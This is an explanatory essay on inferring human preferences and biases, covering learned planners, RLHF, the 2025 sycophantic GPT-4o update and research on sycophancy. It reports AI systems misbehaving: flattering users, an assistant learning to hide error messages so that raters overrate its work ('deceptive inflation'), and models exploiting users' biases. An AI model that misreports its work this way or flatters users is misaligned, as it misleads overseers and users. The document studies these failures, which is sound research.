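An extra assumption can also resolve this example. Let e be the reward for exercising and b the later benefit. If the observer knows that buying is worth −1, the agent's choices imply that

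e + b/2 = −1

e/2 + b/3 = 2

The only solution is e = −16 and b = 30, the original rewards. However, the observer can't get the −1 from the price list, because how much the agent minds paying is part of its preferences.

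## Training a neural network to learn the bias

Researchers using the methods described so far usually wrote down the possible biases in advance. Real people may have biases that nobody has described, so it would be useful to learn the bias from data as well. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested this idea on simulated people. It gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, a common error called the planning fallacy. An observer whose only available explanation for the delay was hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night. An assistant that acted on this conclusion could delete the draft so the student could enjoy writing it again.

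### A planner that training can adjust

Shah and colleagues replaced the hand-written planner with a neural network, a program whose output depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. The network takes a map of a grid world and a reward for each square, and outputs the probability of each action on every square. It is a differentiable planner, so a computer can calculate how a small change in any weight or reward would alter the output. Training makes many such changes, each meant to bring the predicted actions closer to the observed ones.

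The network is a value iteration network, which copies a standard planning method called value iteration. This method calculates each square's value by adding the square's own reward to the value of the best square within reach, and repeats this many times. Each update involves only nearby squares, so the network can apply the same small set of weights everywhere on the grid.

Suppose, as a simplification, that the weight on a neighboring square's value is 1, so a reward of 10 counts in full from any distance. If training lowers the weight to 0.5, the same reward counts for 5 from one step away, 2.5 from two steps and 1.25 from three, so the planner starts to prefer smaller rewards nearby. Training on an impatient person's behavior can lower the weight without anyone specifying the impatience in advance.

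The same network can learn either a planner or a reward. If the observer knows the rewards, training holds them fixed and adjusts the weights until the planner reproduces the person's behavior. If the observer knows the planner, training holds the weights fixed and adjusts the reward on each square.

### Two ways around the ambiguity

The impossibility theorem applies to an observer who knows neither a person's rewards nor how the person plans, since any reward fits the behavior when combined with a suitable planner. Shah and colleagues first assumed that a person plans the same way in similar environments. This rules out a planner that changes arbitrarily from one grid to the next, but it still allows the signs of both the planner and the rewards to be reversed. Their two algorithms therefore each add another assumption.

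The first algorithm assumes that the observer knows what the person wants in some tasks. It trains the planner on those tasks and then uses it to infer the rewards in the others. Suppose the observer knows that Emma, the cake eater from the previous section, prefers tea to coffee. If she orders tea, her planner can't be one that always picks the worst option. Reddy and colleagues had used known goals in a similar way to learn what players wrongly believed about a game's physics.

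The second algorithm needs no known rewards, but it assumes that the person is close to optimal. It has three steps:

1. Simulate an optimal agent on thousands of random grids and train the planner to imitate it.
2. Hold this planner fixed and make a first estimate of the rewards from the person's behavior.
3. Adjust the planner and the rewards together, starting from these values.

The reversed explanation would fit just as well, but training moves in small steps and tends to settle on an explanation near its starting point.

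This safeguard would not help with the smoker. An optimal planner with a high reward for cigarettes already fits his behavior, so the third step would have almost no error to correct. The second algorithm can discover a bias only if the bias produces behavior that an optimal planner wouldn't produce under any reward.

### What learning the bias gained

Shah and colleagues used random grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried a reward or a penalty. Every move could slip sideways. The simulated people had one of five biases:

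- Naive hyperbolic discounting
- Sophisticated hyperbolic discounting
- Myopic planning
- overconfidence, which means expecting the likeliest result of a move to be even likelier than it is, and so walking too close to penalties
- underconfidence, the opposite error, which leads to long detours

An unbiased agent brought the total to six. Each agent had an error-free version and a noisy version that chose by softmax, making 12 demonstrators. Each algorithm received 8,000 demonstrations from each demonstrator. The first algorithm knew the rewards for 7,000 of them and had to infer the rewards for the other 1,000.

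For comparison, Shah and colleagues trained the same network to imitate either an optimal agent or an unbiased softmax agent, then inferred rewards on the fixed assumption that the demonstrator planned the same way. They planned optimally with each method's inferred rewards and scored the method by the true reward this earned, as a percentage of the maximum. The first two columns below average their published results for the error-free and the noisy demonstrators.

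| Method | Error-free | Noisy | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimal choices | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| Network that assumes softmax choices | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
| First algorithm (some known rewards) | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
| Second algorithm (starts near optimal) | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
| Exact planner without a bias | 95.8 | 48.1 | 71.9 |

Across all 12 demonstrators, both learning algorithms beat both fixed assumptions. But with error-free demonstrators, learning did about as well as assuming optimal choices, and with noisy ones, the second algorithm beat the softmax assumption by only one point. Most of its advantage therefore came from not having to know in advance whether people make random errors. The first algorithm learned more about the biases. For noisy Naive and Sophisticated agents, the rewards it inferred yielded almost 99% of the maximum, compared with about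 76% under the softmax assumption.

### What the approximate planner lost

A value iteration network only approximates good planning. To measure how much this affects the results, Shah and colleagues replaced the network with an exact planner, a smoothed form of value iteration that still allows training to adjust the rewards. For the unbiased, error-free agent, the rewards inferred with the exact planner achieved 98.1% of the maximum, compared with 86.9% for the first algorithm and 88.5% for the second, so using the network lowered the result by about 10 percentage points. (The paper's text gives 86.2% for the second algorithm, but its table lists that figure under a variant that alternates between adjusting the planner and the rewards.)

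The exact planner did not model any bias, yet it also did best on all five kinds of error-free biased agents. Shah and colleagues suggest that assuming optimality works so well here because an observer can identify the best square as long as the agent eventually reaches it, and can then score well by going there and staying. An observer can therefore pass this test without understanding the bias.

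With noisy demonstrators, the exact planner did about as badly as the network that assumed optimal choices, so its noise level was probably set too low. The fairest comparison would have been an exact planner with the right noise level, but the published results don't include one. They show that the approximation hurt more than learning helped when demonstrators made no random errors, but not whether this also holds when they do.

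Shah and colleagues called their findings mixed. Learning the planner can be better than relying on a wrong assumption, but they judged this benefit to be much smaller than the loss from approximate planning. They concluded that, for the foreseeable future, systems will need a middle ground between learning everything from data and building in known human biases. They expected learning to become more practical as differentiable planners improved. They also acknowledged that people probably have different biases in different kinds of tasks, which would violate the assumption both algorithms share.

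Another of their results shows why the extra assumptions matter. When they trained the planner and the rewards together without starting near an optimal planner, the network predicted actions on new grids better than any other method for all 12 demonstrators. For example, it predicted 72% of the error-free unbiased agent's actions, compared with 64% for the second algorithm. But its inferred rewards earned only 2.6% of the maximum. The network had probably learned to use the reward map as a code that its own planner could interpret but an optimal planner could not. The experiment produced the problem Steinhardt and Evans had warned about, that a model can predict well and still be wrong about preferences.

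### Inferring how far a person plans

Later researchers have mostly taken the middle ground, specifying the form of a limitation and inferring its size. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) does this for the amount of computation a person spends on a decision. In its opening example, an agent in a maze prefers an orange star to a blue one. When the route to the orange star is harder to find, but not longer, the agent goes to the blue star. Softmax choice can't explain this, because its probabilities depend on how good the options are and not on how hard they are to work out.

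Jacob and colleagues assume that people use an anytime algorithm, a search that can stop at any point with a usable answer. A 20-step search also produces the answer for every smaller budget, so the observer can compare all 20 budgets in the time it takes to compute the largest. This reduces the computation needed for exact inference.

Jacob and colleagues first simulated five agents that searched 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead in mazes with five exits. Their method recovered these search budgets almost perfectly and predicted 44% of the agents' next moves, compared with 20% for a softmax model. They think the remaining errors came from the inferred rewards. If so, the method could infer the wrong preferences even when its estimate of the budget was nearly perfect.

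They then applied the method to records of real people playing a game in which a speaker describes one of three color patches so that a listener can pick it out. A literal speaker calls a purple patch "purple". A speaker who thinks about how the listener might misunderstand may call it "blue" if another patch is also purple. The budget here is the number of rounds of such reasoning. In data from 948 games, the method modeled the weakest pairs of players as purely literal and the stronger pairs as a mixture of both types.

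The records of this game show which patch the speaker meant, which allows a rare check on the model's inferences. With budgets fitted to the players' skill, the model identified the right patch 84.0% of the time, compared with 83.9% for a softmax version and 83.3% for a purely literal model. The test set contained about 4,700 rounds, so each figure has a standard error of about half a percentage point. When Jacob and colleagues fitted budgets to the difficulty of the colors instead, accuracy was 82.7%, slightly below that of the literal model. The inferred budgets plausibly described how people differ, but they barely improved the model's accuracy in identifying what speakers meant.

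In chess, the model predicted 44.2% of players' moves, compared with 42.1% for a network that imitated players without search and 43.8% for the best earlier method for modeling individual differences. The inferred search time rose with the strength of the player and the opponent, and with the time allowed for each move, which suggests that it measures something real about planning. But everyone in these games was trying to win, so the model didn't have to infer what they wanted.

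### Advising a user who may be biased

An assistant that knows neither a user's preferences nor their biases can also learn from how the user reacts to advice. De Peuter and Kaski, in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2023), assume that the user first picks an action and then considers the assistant's suggestion. The probability of switching is

P(switch) = exp(β × gain)/(1 + exp(β × gain))

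The gain is how much better the suggestion seems to the user than their own choice, and β sets how reliably they notice the difference. With β = 1, a user accepts a suggestion that seems better by 2 about 88% of the time, and one that seems worse by 2 about 12% of the time. The bias affects how good the options seem to the user. The assistant updates its beliefs about the reward and the bias after every reaction. It also plans ahead, so it may choose advice partly because different kinds of user would respond to it differently.

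In De Peuter and Kaski's first simulation, users plan a day trip by choosing from 100 places to visit. About half the users have an anchoring bias, which makes them refuse to consider any place more than 500 meters from their current route. Suppose such a user rejects a museum 800 meters from the route. An assistant that ignored anchoring would take this as evidence that the user dislikes museums, while one that allowed for it could first suggest a stop halfway, which would bring the museum within range.

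Across 75 simulated trips, users who received advice had better plans after 18 interactions with the assistant than users of the automated alternatives. De Peuter and Kaski also tested versions that assumed every user had the bias or that none did. After 11 interactions, both did significantly worse than the version that inferred the bias.

In the second simulation, users who over- or underestimated demand managed stocks of three products. They earned an average of 123.7 points unassisted and 185.5 with advice, close to the 187.6 earned by an automated system that knew the true reward. A system that watched the user, inferred the reward and then took over earned 165.6. Inferring the bias again worked better than assuming that everyone was optimistic, pessimistic or unbiased.

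De Peuter and Kaski attribute the assistant's advantage in the day-trip test more to the user's freedom to ignore bad advice than to better inference, since its estimates were only slightly more accurate than those of its rivals. That freedom protects users less if a bias leads them to accept bad suggestions, and De Peuter and Kaski warn that an assistant with an accurate model of someone's biases could exploit them. They did not test an assistant that considers the wrong kind of bias.

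### Reminders for a forgetful user

Zhu and colleagues studied a limitation that grows during the task. Their simulated user starts in a corridor, sees an object in a side room and must then walk to whichever end of a T-shaped maze has the same object. At every step, each memory of having seen the object disappears with probability θ. At θ = 0.4, a single memory has a 0.6³ ≈ 22% chance of lasting three steps, while at least one of four equally old memories survives 62% of the time. A forgetful user therefore benefits from looking at the object for longer, and the simulated user learned to do so. At θ = 0.7, it sometimes went back to check. At θ = 1, it skipped the side room and guessed.

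The observer in this study compared 11 possible values of θ and tracked what a user with each value would probably still remember. An observer who assumed perfect memory might take the user's extra visits to the side room as a sign of liking it. After 45 steps, the study's observer had reduced its initial error by 90%, although in one example it took longer to tell a θ of 0.4 from 0.6. After 100 steps, its average estimate was within 0.01 of the true value.

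Zhu and colleagues then trained an assistant that could do nothing, remind the user of the object for a small penalty, or suggest a move for a larger one. It rarely interrupted users with good memories and gave more reminders to moderately forgetful ones. It mostly suggested moves to users who forgot almost everything immediately, because they would have forgotten a reminder too. The assistant knew which end of the maze was correct, so the study shows how to infer a limitation when the goal is known. If the observer had also been unsure what the user wanted, 100 steps might not have been enough.

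### Language models that build the model

A researcher had to build each of these models for a particular task, but two projects from 2025 use a language model for much of that work. In *AutoToM*, by Zhang, Jin and colleagues, a language model reads a story, proposes which mental states matter, suggests possible values for them and estimates the probabilities used in Bayesian inference. The program starts with a small Bayesian model and adds variables or earlier events if the answer remains too uncertain.

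One story is about Kavya, a florist who sees fresh roses in her shop. A monkey damages them without her knowledge, and she starts arranging them for a customer. The first model includes only the state of the roses, what Kavya observed and what she believes. It gives a 50% probability that she thinks the roses are fresh. The program then adds her action and her goal. Because she wants a beautiful bouquet and is using these roses, she probably believes they are fresh.

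On five sets of such questions, the program averaged 80.9% accuracy. GPT-4o, the language model it used, averaged 63.4% when answering directly. Models that people specified by hand scored 82.7%, so automating this step lowered accuracy by only 1.8 percentage points.

Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, instead use the language model to translate written instructions and pictures into a formal description of the environment and the agent. A separate planning program can then infer goals, beliefs, rewards and the costs of actions. In one set of puzzles, changing the written rules, for example to require two keys for a door instead of one, changes what the same picture implies about a player's goal. The system matched human judgments more closely than several language models did on their own, but, as with Alice and Beth, this agreement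 doesn't show that the human judgments were right.

Neither system infers biases. Ying and colleagues assume softmax choice and beliefs consistent with what the agent has seen. Zhang and colleagues let their program add goals, beliefs, observations and beliefs about other people's minds, but nothing like a discount rate or a planning limit. GPT-4o might still take temptation into account when it estimates how likely a dieter is to eat a donut, but the bias would then be built into a probability, so the program couldn't report or correct it.

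Adding a bias to the list of variables might not be enough. The program keeps a new variable only if the gain in certainty about the answer justifies the extra computation. Allowing for a bias often makes the answer less certain, so the program would tend to leave the bias out in the cases where overconfidence is a danger.

One recent method does infer preferences and several biases together, but the decision-makers it studies are language models. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, allow for noise, discounting, a tendency to repeat the last action, planning only one step ahead, and lapses in which the choice is random. They combine these as

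P(action) = (1 − ε) × [(1 − ω) × P_full + ω × P_one] + ε/n

P_full is the probability of the action when the agent plans to the end, and P_one is the probability when it plans one step ahead. ω is the share of one-step planning, ε is the lapse rate, and n is the number of available actions. Suppose a full planner would contribute four tokens to a common fund with probability 0.5 and a one-step planner with probability 0.1. With 11 possible contributions, ω = 0.2 and ε = 0.05, the combined probability is about 0.40.

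Abels and colleagues tested three language models in three games about shared resources, with up to five rounds per game. They gave the models 24 sets of instructions about what to value. Inferring preferences and biases together predicted new choices better than assuming optimal planning did, and a model fitted to one game helped somewhat to predict choices in the others. The inferred preferences broadly matched the instructions. Where they didn't, the inference may have failed, or the language model may not have followed its instructions. The method assumes exponential discounting, so it doesn't cover the hyperbolic discounting that led Alice to the donut store.

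### Assumptions, scale and human data

| Study | What the observer must know beforehand | Largest task | Real people's behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | How the world works, and either some rewards or that people are nearly optimal | 14 × 14 grids | No |
| Jacob and colleagues | The search method and, in chess, the goal | Chess | Yes, from recorded games |
| De Peuter and Kaski | The possible rewards and the form of the bias | Choosing among 100 places | No |
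| Zhu and colleagues | The environment, the goal and how memories fade | A small maze | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Which types of mental state to consider | Long stories, some with video | No, fictional characters |
| Ying and colleagues | That agents are rational apart from noise | Grid puzzles with two players | Only as judges |
| Abels and colleagues | The form of the preferences and of every bias | Games of up to five rounds | No, language models |

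None of these studies inferred both an unknown preference and an unknown bias from real people's behavior and then checked whether the inferred preference was correct. The color game came closest because its records show what the speakers meant, but modeling the speakers' reasoning barely changed accuracy.

The amount of data differs even more than the table suggests. Shah and colleagues assumed the least about the form of the bias, but they used 8,000 complete policies, each giving an action for every open square. At least half of the 196 squares in a grid were open, so the policies contained at least 784,000 choices by one simulated person. Zhu and colleagues needed at most 100 steps because only one number was unknown, but their observer could not represent someone who remembered the object perfectly and confused the two ends of the maze.

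## Why deep reward modeling did without explicit models of bias

The methods in the previous sections infer what people want from what they do. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues instead asked people to judge an AI system's behavior. They trained a neural network, now usually called a reward model, to predict these judgments, then trained the system to earn high scores from that network. The approach became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) lists ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude among the systems whose developers have used RLHF or a variant.

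RLHF includes only a very simple model of human error. This is a little surprising because Paul Christiano argued in 2015 that a system meant to do better than people needs a good model of their mistakes.

### Comparing two clips

Christiano and colleagues wanted to train systems for tasks that people can recognize but can't demonstrate. Nobody can show a simulated hopping robot how to do a backflip, so inverse reinforcement learning has no behavior to start from. But anyone can watch two short films of the robot and say which looks more like a backflip. Their method runs three processes at the same time:

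1. The system acts, and ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts it to collect more of the reward that the reward model predicts.
2. A person watches two clips of the system's behavior, each one or two seconds long. The person says which is better, that they are equally good, or that they can't be compared.
3. Training adjusts the reward model to predict all the answers so far.

The robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of the researchers' time. On eight standard robotics tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match a system trained on the true reward. Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons, the system learned a good deal on most of the seven games, but it never got past the first level of Qbert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In a racing game, raters gave credit for any progress toward passing another car,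 and the system did better than one trained with the same algorithm on the game's own score.

The method was also cheap. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing.

A system trained on comparisons can do better than the people who make them, as the backflips show, unlike a system that imitates people. But it is still limited by how well those people can tell good behavior from bad, so Christiano's earlier argument applies to their judgments.

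### The softmax rule for two clips

The reward model gives a reward to each moment of a clip. If R₁ and R₂ are the totals for the two clips, the predicted probability that a person prefers clip 1 is

P(clip 1) = exp(R₁)/(exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

This is softmax choice between two options with α = 1, the rule behind the diner's choice of curry or salad. Dividing the top and bottom by exp(R₁) gives

P(clip 1) = 1/(1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂)))

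so only the difference in reward matters. Statisticians know this formula as the Bradley–Terry model, and chess ratings work in a similar way, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. Fixing α at 1 loses nothing here, because the network can make all its rewards larger or smaller to fit the choices.

Christiano and colleagues made one change, which was to assume a 10% chance that the rater answers at random. This turns P into 0.9P + 0.05. When the gap in reward is 5, the original formula predicts that 99.3% of answers will favor the better clip, while the adjusted formula predicts 94.4%. They made this change because people sometimes make mistakes even when the answer is obvious, whereas softmax choice alone predicts almost no mistakes when the gap is large.

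Christiano and colleagues add up the rewards without discounting. In a footnote, they explain that this amounts to assuming the rater doesn't care when something good happens within a clip. They write that it would also be reasonable to include a discount function or to infer the rater's own. So they considered adding part of the model that Evans and colleagues used, but left it out.

### Random errors and a shared bias

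Suppose answer A is better than answer B, and many raters compare the two. With the allowance for random answers set to zero, the reward gap that fits best is

R(A) − R(B) = ln(share who choose A / share who choose B)

If raters make only random errors and 70% of them choose A, the fitted gap is ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ +0.85, and the reward model ranks the answers correctly. But suppose B flatters the reader, and this leads 60% of raters to choose it. The fitted gap is then ln(0.4/0.6) ≈ −0.41, and the reward model ranks the worse answer first. More comparisons only narrow the margin of error (95%) around each figure:

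| Comparisons | Random errors, 70% choose A | Shared bias, 40% choose A |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.85 ± 0.43 | −0.41 ± 0.40 |
| 1,000 | 0.85 ± 0.14 | −0.41 ± 0.13 |
| 10,000 | 0.85 ± 0.04 | −0.41 ± 0.04 |

A careful analyst might still doubt that B is better after 100 comparisons, but 10,000 would remove that doubt even though the conclusion is wrong.

Changing the noise level would not help. The formula requires α times the gap to equal −0.41, so the gap is negative for every positive α. The 10% allowance makes the error slightly worse, moving the fitted gap to −0.45, because treating some votes on each side as random leaves the remaining votes more one-sided.

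An explicit model of the bias could correct the ranking by adding a term b for the pull of flattery:

ln(share who choose A / share who choose B) = true gap − b

With b = 1.25, a true gap of 0.85 produces roughly the votes in the last column, but so does a gap of −0.41 with no bias, or a gap of 2 with b = 2.41. As with Emma and her cake, we can't tell from the choices how much is preference and how much is bias. A designer would have to estimate b from questions whose better answer is already known, then assume that flattery biases votes by the same amount on other questions.

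### Possible reasons for leaving the bias out

Some of the reasons for using such a simple model appear in the researchers' own writing. Others are inferences from what they did.

Learning from someone's judgments of finished behavior doesn't seem to require a model of how that person plans. Alice ate a donut because she was standing at the door of the donut store. Someone watching a film of her walk isn't tempted, and a tendency to put off work doesn't change which of two clips looks better. Discounting also makes almost no difference over a few seconds. Even for a person with k = 1 per day, a reward two seconds away loses only about 0.002% of its value. Leaving out temptation and procrastination therefore did little harm when paid raters watched robots.

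This reason is much weaker when the rater is also the person who benefits. Someone who rates an answer to their own question is in Alice's position, because a flattering answer is pleasant at once and any harm comes later. False beliefs can mislead a rater as easily as a walker, because they don't depend on planning. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham et al., 2026) also argues that raters often neglect an answer's later consequences.

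One reason is scale, which Christiano and colleagues partly gave themselves. They described their main contribution as extending human feedback to deep reinforcement learning. An earlier method by Wilson and colleagues also learned from comparisons of clips but used Bayesian inference, and Christiano and colleagues doubted that it would extend to complex tasks or real human answers. Exact inference was already slow for one lunch choice and was infeasible for the weights of a neural network. Instead of computing a posterior, Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models on different samples of the answers and asked people about the clips on which the models' predictions differed most. They called this a crude approximation, and in some tasks it worked worse than picking clips at random.

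But scale explains only why they gave up the posterior. A bias term such as b, or a discount rate, adds just one or two numbers to the formula, and the same training could fit them along with the network's weights. The allowance for random answers was one such addition, and it required almost no extra work.

A better explanation is that researchers had no error model they trusted enough to add. Shah and colleagues wrote that it "seems hopeless to know exactly which bias a person is displaying." They described it as natural, in an era of deep learning, to avoid mathematical models of people that depend on specific assumptions, but they also wrote that anyone who knew all the possible biases in advance should certainly use such models. Their own attempt to learn the bias from data had mixed results. A slightly wrong model of people can sometimes lead to a badly wrong reward.

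The difficulty was probably greater for text, though this is again an inference. There seems to have been no formula as well established as hyperbolic discounting for how length, a confident tone or agreement with the reader's opinions affects the reader's comparison of two essays.

Researchers could also reduce errors by making the judgments easier. Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare clips rather than score them because the comparisons were more consistent. They chose the length of the clips partly by how long raters needed to understand them, and they told raters what to look for. In one task they asked raters to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and the raters' answers then trained the robot better than error-free answers based on the true reward. Scalable oversight is now the name for work on helping people supervise AI systems whose behavior is hard to judge.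 This work plausibly drew effort away from modeling bias, but the 2017 paper doesn't present the two as alternatives.

Evans and Stuhlmüller, who had worked on the earlier models, had also turned to other projects. In September 2016, Kumar reported that they were working with David Krueger on predicting people's considered judgments from signals that are easier to obtain. With David Abel, they were studying how a human teacher's feedback could keep a learning system from taking catastrophic actions. Both projects concern what people say about behavior more than what their own behavior reveals. Evans later co-wrote TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tests whether language models repeat common human falsehoods.

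This can only be a small part of the explanation. Christiano and colleagues thank Evans for reading drafts of their paper, so they were in contact with someone who knew the alternative well. Other researchers also kept studying biased planners, as the two previous sections show.

The simple model also worked well on the first tasks. On the robotics tasks, comparisons by people were at least half as efficient as error-free ones, and sometimes just as efficient. On most Atari games, they were about as useful as error-free comparisons or somewhat less so. A strong shared bias would have trained the systems toward the wrong behavior and lowered their true scores. Given these results and the lack of a well-tested replacement, Christiano and colleagues had little reason to complicate the formula.

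### The flattering update to ChatGPT

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the language model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives OpenAI's explanation. The company trains its models on several reward signals at once, which reflect whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, follow its published rules for its models, and are liked by users. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery. It called this an early assessment, and its account includes no experiment isolating the effect of the buttons.

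The weighting matters because the signals can favor different answers. Suppose the main signal favors an honest answer by 0.5 and the thumbs signal favors a flattering one by 0.41. The honest answer wins if both signals have a weight of 1, but raising only the thumbs signal's weight above about 1.2 makes the flattering answer win.

OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Its standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and relied on the users' reactions. Those users probably had the same weakness for agreeable answers as the users whose ratings had trained the model, in which case their approval couldn't reveal the problem.

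*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, reproduces the company's first explanation, which was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In Alice's case, this corresponds to recording many choices made at the door of the donut store and few made at the start of the walk.

### How a small preference for agreement grows

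Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to affirm what a user believes even when the belief is false or unwise. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, studied how training turns a modest bias in raters into a strong one in the model. RLHF usually rewards a language model for high scores but penalizes it for moving far from its original behavior. In the ideal case, the trained model's probability of giving an answer is

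P(answer) ∝ P_original(answer) × exp(β × reward)

where β measures how strongly training pursues the reward.

To illustrate, suppose a model originally agrees with a user's false belief half the time. Raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time, so the reward model scores it 0.41 higher. Each unit of β multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5:

| β | Share of answers that agree with the false belief |
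|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 60% |
| 5 | 88% |
| 10 | 98% |

A 60–40 split among raters can thus produce a model that agrees almost every time. The effect is smaller if the original model is confident of the facts. A model that initially agreed 1% of the time would agree about 7% of the time at β = 5.

Shapira and colleagues also worked out which bias in the raters produces such a reward gap. When the Bradley–Terry formula fits the raters' choices, the gap depends on the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer to the correcting one, averaged over all pairs, so a majority of votes for agreement doesn't guarantee it. Suppose the agreeing answer wins 60% of the votes in nine pairs but only 1% in a tenth, where agreeing would be absurd. The agreeing answers win 54% of all votes, but the average log-odds are (9 × 0.41 − 4.60)/10 ≈ −0.09, so the reward model gives correcting answers a slightly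 higher reward on average.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favor agreement, using questions with known answers, including some from TruthfulQA. In each prompt, a user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. They generated 64 answers per prompt that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score in roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

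They then had a language model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts where the reward model favored agreement and decreased on the others. The reward models therefore encouraged correction in most cases. The prompts were designed to invite agreement, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

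Raters might prefer agreement because a supportive answer seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that shared mistakes have the strongest effect when the person who asked the question also rates the answers. ChatGPT's thumbs buttons collect this kind of rating.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. In the illustration, a penalty of 0.41 keeps agreement at 50% for every β. They prove that the right penalty prevents any increase in sycophancy while changing the trained model as little as possible. The penalty plays the same role as the bias term b, so it brings back an explicit model of one bias. It requires a program that can reliably recognize agreement, even when a user only hints at a belief. Training may also teach the language model to exploit that program's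 mistakes. Shapira and colleagues did not test the penalty, but they cite an earlier study by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar one reduced sycophancy.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

Carl took the long road because he believed the noodle shop was open. Raters can make the same kind of mistake when they see only part of what an AI system did. Lang and colleagues describe an assistant that installs software while a rater reads a log of its work. The assistant can add a command that hides error messages, and if the installation then fails, the log looks the same as if the assistant had never tried.

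For example, if a rater believes there is a 10% chance that an empty log hides a failure (worth −6) and a 90% chance that the assistant made no attempt (worth 0), an empty log seems worth 0.1 × (−6) + 0.9 × 0 = −0.6.

| What happens | True value | What the log contains | Value to the rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation works | 6 | Success | 6 |
| It fails and the error is visible | −5 | Error message | −5 |
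| It fails and the error is hidden | −6 | Nothing | −0.6 |
| No attempt | 0 | Nothing | −0.6 |

If the installation works half the time, trying openly is worth 0.5 on average and hiding errors is worth 0. But to the rater, hiding errors looks worth 2.7, so RLHF trains the assistant to hide them. Every rating is sensible given the rater's beliefs, and none comes from random error or temptation. Hiding errors would stop looking better only if the rater were more than 83% sure that an empty log meant a hidden failure.

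Too much suspicion causes a different problem. In another of Lang and colleagues' examples, a successful installation normally leaves no message, and the rater suspects that silence means the assistant did nothing. The assistant then learns to produce long logs that the rater would rather not read. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving they did last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

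Lang and colleagues call the first behavior deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. They prove that if events fully determine what the rater sees, and RLHF prefers a behavior other than the best one, that behavior must involve at least one of these two. Their analysis assumes that the rater has incomplete information but otherwise follows the softmax rule. They cite Evans's work among the evidence that real people don't follow this rule, and they expect the problems in practice to be at least as bad.

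A designer who knows what raters believe when they see each log can build those beliefs into the formula. The value of a log is then the average value of the events that might have produced it, weighted by the rater's beliefs, much as Evans and colleagues averaged over the states their agent thought possible. Lang and colleagues tried this with a simulated rater in four small cases where standard RLHF had learned the wrong behavior. Including the rater's beliefs led to the best behavior in three of them.

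They attributed one of the three successes to luck, because a harmful reward fitted the ratings equally well. The failure also happened because more than one reward fitted the ratings. When an installation works, the log looks the same whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors, so the ratings contain no information about how much the rater would mind errors being hidden.

Lang and colleagues prove that where no such ambiguity remains, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. Finding out what raters believe is harder, because beliefs differ from person to person and nobody forms them about every detail of a complex computer system. Lang and colleagues suggest modeling only what raters expect about the features that matter to them.

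They also describe ways to avoid modeling beliefs. Raters could see everything in a small, expensive sample of cases and only the log in the rest. Raters could also question the AI system about what it did, though nobody yet knows how to ensure its answers reflect the information it has.

### Loss aversion in a training objective

A more widely used method borrows its formula from the psychology of bias, but for a different purpose. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) starts from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses. In its standard form, a gain of z feels worth z^0.88, and a loss of the same size feels worth −2.25 × z^0.88. Winning $100 therefore feels worth about 58, and losing $100 feels worth about −129.

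KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization) trains a language model on answers that people have marked as good or bad, rather than on comparisons between answers. It treats an answer as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point and adjusts the model to increase the value a person would perceive. In tests by Ethayarajh and colleagues on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or outperformed a leading method based on comparisons. It could match that method with up to 90% fewer examples of good answers. KTO remains in use, for example in *MR-Align* (2025), which trains reasoning models to be more factual.

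Evans and colleagues modeled temptation to find the preference behind it. KTO instead takes perceived value as the goal, so it does not correct anyone's bias. If a user marks a flattering answer as good, KTO makes such answers more likely, so it would not have protected against the problem with GPT-4o.

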